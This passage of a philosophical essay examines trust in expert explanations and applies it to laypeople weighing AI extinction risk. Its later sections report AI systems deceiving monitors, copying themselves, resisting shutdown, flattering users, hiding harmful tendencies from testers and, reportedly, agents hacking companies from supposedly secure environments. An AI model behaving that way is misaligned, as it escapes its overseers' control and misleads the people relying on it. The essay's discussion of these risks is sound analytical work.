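Laypeople do seem to miss such limits when nobody points them out. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), laypeople judged scientific conclusions to be more general and more credible than experts did, although most of the laypeople had been to university. An authority who simplifies by leaving out the limits may give people a roughly true belief but a poor sense of when to apply it.

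### Can someone fake clarity?

So far the people giving explanations have mostly been honest. In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), C. Thi Nguyen considers what a dishonest person could do. We can't investigate every question indefinitely, so we need a signal for when to stop. Nguyen thinks we often use the feeling of clarity, because understanding something makes it easier to think about and so tends to bring that feeling. But the feeling can also occur without understanding, and anyone who knows how to produce it can get us to stop inquiring before we find the flaws in what they told us.

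A man who believes that a secret committee controls the weather could explain any weather at once, in his own words. If the summer is dry, the committee wanted to ruin the farmers, and if it is wet, the committee wanted to hide the drought it had planned. He could handle new cases just as quickly. Judged by his performance, he would seem to have most of the abilities on Hills's list. He lacks a correct explanation, which Hills's account requires, but he can't tell that from how things feel to him.

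A meteorologist is at a disadvantage here because her theory doesn't fit every possible August, so she has to say that she doesn't know why this one was so wet. The committee theory is satisfying partly because nothing could count against it. One way to tell the two theories apart is to ask their proponents what weather would surprise them. The vaccine student could pass a similar test, since she could say which figures would have justified her worry.

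Nguyen's argument is a problem for Lackey's suggestion that laypeople can choose between disagreeing experts partly by who explains things clearly. It is less of a problem for Jäger and Malfatti, who want authorities to improve people's understanding and not just make them feel enlightened. But the feeling can mislead an authority too. A teacher who sees her pupils' faces light up has some evidence that the lesson went well, and might not think to test them with a problem they haven't seen before.

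Training may not do much to protect people from bad explanations. Psychologists have long studied whether irrelevant neuroscience makes a bad explanation more satisfying. One such experiment, *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (2024), found that experts were no better than other people at telling good explanations from bad ones.

The evidence that clarity makes people stop inquiring is mixed. Scharrer's participants felt less need to ask an expert after reading something easy, as Nguyen would predict. But the students who watched Salzmann's plain videos were about as likely as the others to say they would watch another video or get the full paper, and Salzmann and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which plain summaries made people more interested in reading the study. All these results are based on what people said they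 would do. They may never open the paper they said they would read, or may call a doctor after all when they have to take the medicine themselves.

Verdicts end inquiry too, and they are often meant to. A patient who takes her doctor's word about grapefruit doesn't plan to look into it further. If the doctor is wrong, the patient will stay wrong until somebody else corrects her. Nguyen's point is no reason to prefer verdicts, though it is a reason for anyone who offers explanations to check what people can do with them.

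### Testing what people can do

*Causal knowledge promotes behavioral self-regulation* (2017) comes closer to checking this than the studies of attitudes do. The experiments concerned how carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, like water in a bath. If the tap supplies ten litres a minute and the drain removes five, turning the tap down to eight still leaves the water rising by three litres a minute. Many people wrongly expect the level to fall as soon as the inflow does.

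Participants made a series of decisions in a simulated world where pursuing an economic goal changed the climate. Those who had been told beforehand how emissions, their build-up and warming were connected made better decisions, close to the best possible. The basic result was the same when an invented population of bacteria replaced the climate.

These participants learned the connections by being told about them and could then use them, which supports Boyd and Hazlett against philosophers who doubt that people can gain this ability from testimony. Using the connections is also much better evidence of understanding than a rise in worry or acceptance. But a defender of the belief-transfer account could reply that participants might have done just as well if an expert had instead given them a rule, such as "never emit more than five units a turn". The explanation would be more useful than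 the rule if the drain then slowed to three units and nobody revised the rule.

Researchers could test the two accounts more directly with the vaccine problem. They would tell all participants that 9 of the 14 ill people were vaccinated, then randomly assign the participants to three groups. A doctor would tell the first group only that the vaccine works. She would explain the percentages to the second group, and would ask the third how many people had been vaccinated overall and let them work it out. When asked whether the vaccine works, the first group might do as well as the others, and perhaps better, since some people in the third group would get the arithmetic wrong.

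The next question would be about seat belts, or about a vaccine that really doesn't work, and here the accounts predict different results. If Jäger is right about what authorities can provide, the second and third groups should do better. A further question should be one that the conversation doesn't equip anyone to answer, such as whether the vaccine is safe with a particular medicine. The right response is to ask someone. If Grundmann is right to worry, the people who got explanations will be more likely to answer it themselves.

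It would also be worth showing all three groups a campaigner's leaflet a few months later. People who had only the doctor's word might have forgotten which doctor it was. Those who had understood the percentages might have forgotten them too. If so, the explanation would have taken more of the doctor's time and left them no better off.

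## What follows for laypeople who accept conclusions about AI risk on others' word?

Many people know what some experts have concluded about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) but little about why, much like someone who has heard only that the vaccine works. The best-known conclusion is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists pandemics and nuclear war as other risks of this kind. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies.

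Suppose a reader called Nora sees these names and comes to believe that AI could cause human extinction. Her neighbour Owen dismisses the risk because he has heard that Yann LeCun, another leading researcher, puts the chance at about zero. Neither has read an argument on the subject, and Nora couldn't say how an AI system might kill everyone, while Owen couldn't say what would prevent it.

### How much did the signatories say?

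The sentence gives no probability or date for extinction, and no reason to expect it. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign, as long as they both think the risk deserves priority. The Center wanted to open discussion and to make it widely known that a growing number of experts and public figures take the most severe risks seriously. A short sentence suits those aims, and a longer one with an argument would probably have lost signatures.

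A list of signatures is also weaker evidence than the 97% figure in the climate experiments. That figure is a proportion of climate scientists, but the list doesn't show how many people saw the sentence and declined to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentions that no leaders from Meta had signed, but doesn't mention other refusals. Some signatories are experts on pandemics, nuclear weapons or the climate. Their names show that the worry extends beyond computer science, but Nora shouldn't count them as authorities on AI.

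Experts who estimate p(doom), slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, disagree widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of 0% from LeCun, about 50% from Hinton, and almost 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating this probability, so each estimate rests on personal judgements about matters such as how soon powerful AI will arrive and how hard it will be to control.

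### What do the two accounts say about Nora and Owen?

On Zagzebski's account, Nora may believe what the signatories believe if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth that way than by working it out herself. The same reasoning could also justify Owen in believing LeCun. Both could be justified on this account even though they can't both be right about whether the risk is serious, because a careful person can have a justified false belief. But the account doesn't help them resolve their disagreement. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a more limited rule, that a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a narrow range of cases. Nora and Owen already follow this rule and still disagree, because they defer to different authorities.

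The main argument for preemption doesn't help laypeople either, because it relies on success rates, and nobody has a success rate at predicting human extinction. Hinton and LeCun both have excellent records in developing neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, but authority on a question requires a well-founded belief about that question. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* points out that laypeople need evidence to identify an authority, but believing someone on her authority means not relying on their own assessment of the evidence.

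Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, draws on Goldman for ways to judge experts who compete for your trust, including whether the authorities agree, how well they have done before, and whether they have interests or biases. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites a large survey of AI researchers in which roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. So the experts Nora trusts are not a fringe group, but they don't speak for a consensus. Their interests are harder to judge, because the company heads who signed might gain if people think their products are extremely powerful, or lose if governments restrict them. LeCun may have had similar interests, since he was working for Meta, which is in the same business.

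Jäger need not object to Nora or Owen taking an expert's word, but he would say that they have received no help with understanding the question. In Croce's terms, the signatories are at most authorities of belief for Nora, and even that is doubtful, since a sentence addressed to the whole world can't be tailored to her particular needs. The same verdict applies to Owen, and it would still apply if one of them turned out to be right.

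### Would news change their minds?

Suppose Nora and Owen read that a company has found a way to stop its AI systems copying themselves to other computers. A week later they read that a new system can work unsupervised for several days. The 2023 sentence doesn't mention how AI might cause extinction, so Nora can't use it to decide whether to worry less after the first story and more after the second, and Owen can't use it to decide whether to start worrying. They can only wait to see whether the people they trust change their minds.

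To do better, they need to know how the danger is supposed to arise. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, set out three conditions for "loss of control", in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly:

1. The systems have capabilities that could undermine human control, such as planning over long periods, deceiving the people who monitor them, and copying themselves.
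2. They have a tendency to use those capabilities harmfully.
3. People deploy them where they can do great damage, for example with access to an electricity grid.

The second condition is probably the hardest for a newcomer to believe. A person might deliberately instruct a system to cause harm, but a system can also acquire the wrong goal by accident. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. This is harmless in a simple test, but the worry is that a much more capable system with a mistaken goal might resist correction.

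Suppose, to use invented numbers, there is a 50% chance that AI systems become capable enough, a 40% chance that such systems would have the harmful tendency, and a 50% chance that people would then deploy them somewhere dangerous. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. A safeguard that halved the second figure would lower the total to 5%, while an advance that raised only the first to 80% would increase it to 16%. Nobody knows the real figures, and one change can affect several of them, since a more capable system may also be better at hiding a harmful tendency from its testers. Even without numbers, Nora could use the three conditions to see roughly why each news story matters.

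They also help Owen find out what he is relying on. According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts who think catastrophe implausible argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, and others argue that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. If Owen's expert holds the first view, each advance in AI capabilities is some evidence against it. If the expert holds the second, Owen should take more notice when monitoring fails. For example, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, report that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

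This is only part of the case about extinction. Losing control of an AI system would not necessarily kill everyone, and people might also use AI to help make biological weapons. A reader who knew only the three conditions could not judge how likely extinction is, but she would at least know what to ask about next.

### Is a borrowed belief irrational, or only incomplete?

A belief is irrational if the person who holds it lacks good enough reasons for it. It is incomplete, in the sense used here, if the person doesn't understand why it is true. Hardwig's belief that smoking causes lung cancer was rational but incomplete. Someone could also know every step of an argument about AI but believe its conclusion irrationally, because they refuse to consider any objection.

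Nora's belief is clearly incomplete, but whether it is irrational depends on what she believes. If she thinks only that AI *could* cause extinction, meaning the chance isn't negligible, her belief doesn't need much support. Suppose one expert says the chance is 20%, another says it is zero, and she has no reason to prefer either. If she gave them equal weight, she would estimate 10%. To get below 1%, she would have to give the second expert more than 95% of the weight. Owen has done something like this without any special reason to think LeCun is right.

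Owen could reply that averaging gives alarming estimates too much influence. One expert who says 100% raises the average to 10% even if nine others say zero. He could add that people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers, so counting specialists would also exaggerate the risk. These are good reasons not to take the average literally, but they don't justify near-certainty that the worried experts are wrong, and a large minority of researchers seem to share the worry. So if we go by testimony alone, Nora's modest belief is better supported than Owen's dismissal. If she believed that extinction was *likely*, she would be choosing among experts just as arbitrarily as he is.

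Opinion polls measure concern about AI, but they don't show how many people understand the reasons for concern and how many only take others' word for it. The Center for AI Safety's press release cites a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. Someone who has studied AI safety for a year could give the same answer as someone who has only seen *The Terminator*.

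### Do AI researchers know the arguments?

Nora and Owen both assume that people who are good at building AI understand the arguments about its risks. Severin Field's survey gives them some reason to doubt this. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. He asked them how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. These were the results for the safety terms:

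| Term | Rough meaning | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to check and control systems that become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
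| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Instrumental convergence is central to many arguments for AI risk. A system is unlikely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if someone switches it off, so a capable system might resist being switched off even if nobody designed it to. Only 21% of the experts in Field's paper knew the idea well or fairly well, and the abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it.

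The survey tested whether people recognised terms, though, and someone can grasp an idea without knowing its name. Of the experts, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence. Safety terms weren't the only unfamiliar ones either, since 41% of the experts didn't know what a Markov random field was or had only heard of it. So Field has shown that many AI researchers haven't read much about AI safety, but not that they don't understand the risk.

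He also suggests that scepticism about the risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only -0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But people may read about AI safety because they are already worried, which would produce the same pattern. The sample also included few safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship that funded the study.

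Field then gave each expert one of four short texts to read. Three warned about advanced technology in different ways, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text the experts read. The warnings may still have taught them something, because Field measured agreement, not understanding.

The safety researchers, in turn, knew less than the others about some machine-learning concepts. Croce distinguished skill in research from skill in explaining it to novices, but Nora has an earlier problem. AI research and the study of AI risk are different subjects, and being brilliant at one doesn't make someone an authority on the other. Before giving much weight to a famous person's view on either side, she could check whether that person has written about the arguments.

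### Who explains the risk to laypeople?

The International AI Safety Report is a candidate. More than 100 experts guided it, including people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio chaired it, and Hinton was a senior adviser, so Nora shouldn't count it as independent confirmation of the sentence they both signed. But its contributors also include Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who are much less inclined to expect a catastrophe from superintelligent AI.

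Bengio and colleagues say that experts disagree and explain what would have to happen for people to lose control, but they don't say how likely extinction is. On Jäger and Malfatti's account, this is more useful to Nora than the 2023 sentence, because it connects her belief about extinction to things she can find out about. It may still look disappointing on the belief-transfer account, because she wanted to know whether to worry and they don't tell her.

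Croce's idea of group knowledge applies to the facts about AI that different contributors supply, but it doesn't provide a group opinion about extinction for Nora to adopt. According to a disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair or of anyone in the writing or advisory groups.

The Report is also long and written mainly for policymakers. Its evidence stops before December 2025, and parts of it are already out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour. In late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The February edition was still the current one in November 2026, though, when *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cited it alongside a UN scientific panel's preliminary report from July. A reader who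 learned the three conditions from the Report would have a useful framework but would need newer information about the first condition.

Popular explanations are easier to read and take clearer sides. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that companies train AI systems without being able to choose the goals those systems end up with, and that a system far more intelligent than people would kill everyone in pursuing those goals. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this ends in superintelligence.

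Nora would learn more from the two together than from either alone. Yudkowsky and Soares would help her see why a very capable system might be dangerous even if nobody wanted it to be. Kapoor and his colleagues would make her ask whether such a system is coming, and how much time people and institutions will have to adapt. If she read only one side, she might feel that everything was clear, and Nguyen warns that this feeling can lead people to stop inquiring too early.

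### Could a chatbot explain it?

A chatbot has an advantage over any book, because Nora can tell it what she believes and ask about whatever puzzles her. Whether it could count as an authority is disputed. *Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) argues that AI systems can't be experts, because expertise requires a relation to understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack. According to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, this argument covers large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and allows AI only a weak kind of authority in certain contexts. However, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine think that a person and an AI system can together be both an expert and an authority when the person uses the system well.

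Their claim about abilities looks much weaker now than it did in 2024. Croce thinks an expert's function is to advance a field, and AI systems have begun to do this. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and improve programs, found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine could answer that AlphaEvolve and the researchers who set its task made up a hybrid expert. But if AlphaEvolve did much of the creative work, it is hard to deny that it has some of the abilities on Croce's list.

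Finding a faster mathematical method doesn't show that an AI system has good judgement about AI risk. Bengio and colleagues call AI capabilities "jagged" because leading systems can excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. Judging AI risk also requires what Elgin calls significance, a sense of which facts matter. A chatbot might explain instrumental convergence well but be a poor guide to which new safeguards are promising.

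Their claim about understanding is harder to test. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that language models now routinely pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. But a model can give a fluent answer without using the processes by which people form, test and revise beliefs. Today's models seem to have a good deal of understanding in some subjects if understanding consists of abilities like those on Hills's list, but they may have none if it also requires beliefs or consciousness.

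Rico Hauswald avoids this question by redefining authority. As Bell reports his view, an epistemic authority is anything whose features indicate the truth strongly enough that you should believe what they suggest. A reliable AI system could qualify even if it has no beliefs. Bell objects that tree rings would qualify too, since they reliably show a tree's age. This good objection also shows why Hauswald's definition can't help with Nora's problem, since tree rings can give her a true belief about a tree's age without being able to find out what she has misunderstood about trees.

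Bell prefers to treat chatbots *as if* they were human sources, which means asking about agreement, track record and bias again. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that chatbots present a new challenge because our strategies for judging familiar sources don't settle whether to believe them. For example, if two doctors examine Nora separately and reach the same diagnosis, she has more reason to believe it, but two chatbots may agree about AI risk only because they learned from much the same text. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, suggest that AI may be a new case that belongs with both experts and scientific instruments. If so, Nora may need to ask how a chatbot's makers built and tested it, as well as whether it sounds knowledgeable.

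Bias is a particular problem here, because the companies that make the leading chatbots have a large stake in what people think about AI risk. Bell also mentions sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If Nora asks why AI is so dangerous and Owen asks why people exaggerate the danger, both might get a persuasive answer. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

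Chatbots can still serve as explainers. Nora could ask one for the best case on each side, check its factual claims elsewhere, and have it set her problems to test whether she has understood. Lange thinks that what an AI system says should usually add to a person's reasons, not replace them. This seems right for AI risk, where nobody can check a chatbot's record of predictions about extinction. If Nora sees for herself why a system might resist being switched off, she no longer needs to take the chatbot's word for that step in the argument.

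### Should Nora learn, borrow or suspend judgement?

Nora's first option is to learn the argument. She has more reason to do this than the patient on simvastatin had to learn about enzymes, because AI changes quickly, her advisers disagree, and she may have to defend her view to Owen. She doesn't need to become an expert. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public isn't equipped to settle disagreements between experts, but Nora can still find out what they disagree about. She could realistically aim to learn the three conditions and the best-known reason for doubting each. The main danger is that easy explanations can make her overconfident.

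If she has no time for this, she can keep her belief and say that it relies on other people's judgment. Members of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website whose users often discuss AI risk, distinguish independent impressions from all-things-considered beliefs. Your independent impression is what you would think based only on your own assessment of the arguments, while your all-things-considered belief also takes into account what other people think. Nora might say, "I don't find the arguments I've heard very convincing, but since so many researchers are worried, I put the chance at about 5%." Owen would then know that her 5% comes mostly from the researchers.

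This prevents double counting. If Nora persuades ten friends and all eleven tell Owen that AI could cause extinction, he may think he has heard eleven independent opinions, when they are all repeating one group of signatories. The distinction is also compatible with preemption. Nora could defer entirely in her all-things-considered belief while keeping a separate impression that she tries to improve, much as Grundmann's lay mathematician practises proving theorems he already believes.

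But Sloman and Rabb's experiments suggest that people aren't always good at keeping track of what they have borrowed. Nora could write down whose word she is taking, exactly what they said, and when. "Hinton and Bengio, May 2023, that the risk deserves global priority" is a much more useful note than "experts say AI will kill us", because she will know whose views to check next year and won't credit them with a prediction they didn't make.

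The remaining option is to suspend judgement, which Hardwig recommends when the best experts disagree. This makes good sense when the question is whether AI *will* cause extinction, but it doesn't mean treating the chance as zero. Someone who has no idea whether her house will catch fire can still buy insurance, and Nora can support safety testing without deciding whether the chance is 5% or 50%. If Owen suspended judgement, he would have to stop dismissing the danger, because he could no longer assume it was too small to matter.

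### Can a clever argument lead her anywhere?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objects to the first option in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He describes reading an eccentric theory of ancient history and finding it convincing, then finding the rebuttal just as convincing, and then the reply to the rebuttal. He realised that a skilled writer could persuade him of almost anything on this subject. He thinks it can be sensible for someone in that position to ignore the arguments and believe what most experts believe. If Nora starts following arguments about AI, she may end up agreeing with whichever clever person she reads last.

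Alexander is right that a layperson finding an argument convincing is often poor evidence that its conclusion is true. His advice works well for ancient history, where historians largely agree that the eccentric theories are wrong. It works less well for AI risk, where experts' estimates run from about zero to nearly 100%, so "believe the experts" doesn't tell Nora what to believe. Refusing to listen to arguments wouldn't protect her from clever people either. Someone who wants to mislead her could list impressive names from one side and leave out the other.

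His objection is also about belief, and Nora can try to understand an argument without letting it decide what she believes. She could write down her estimate of the risk before reading Yudkowsky and Soares, again afterwards, and once more after reading Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan. If it went from 5% to 60% and back to 5%, she would have good evidence that she can't yet judge these arguments well, and she should keep treating her estimate as borrowed from others. But she might be able to explain why an AI system could resist being switched off, and why some researchers doubt that anyone will build one that could do so successfully. The next time she reads about a new safeguard, she could ask whether it was tested on a system that had detected it was being tested.
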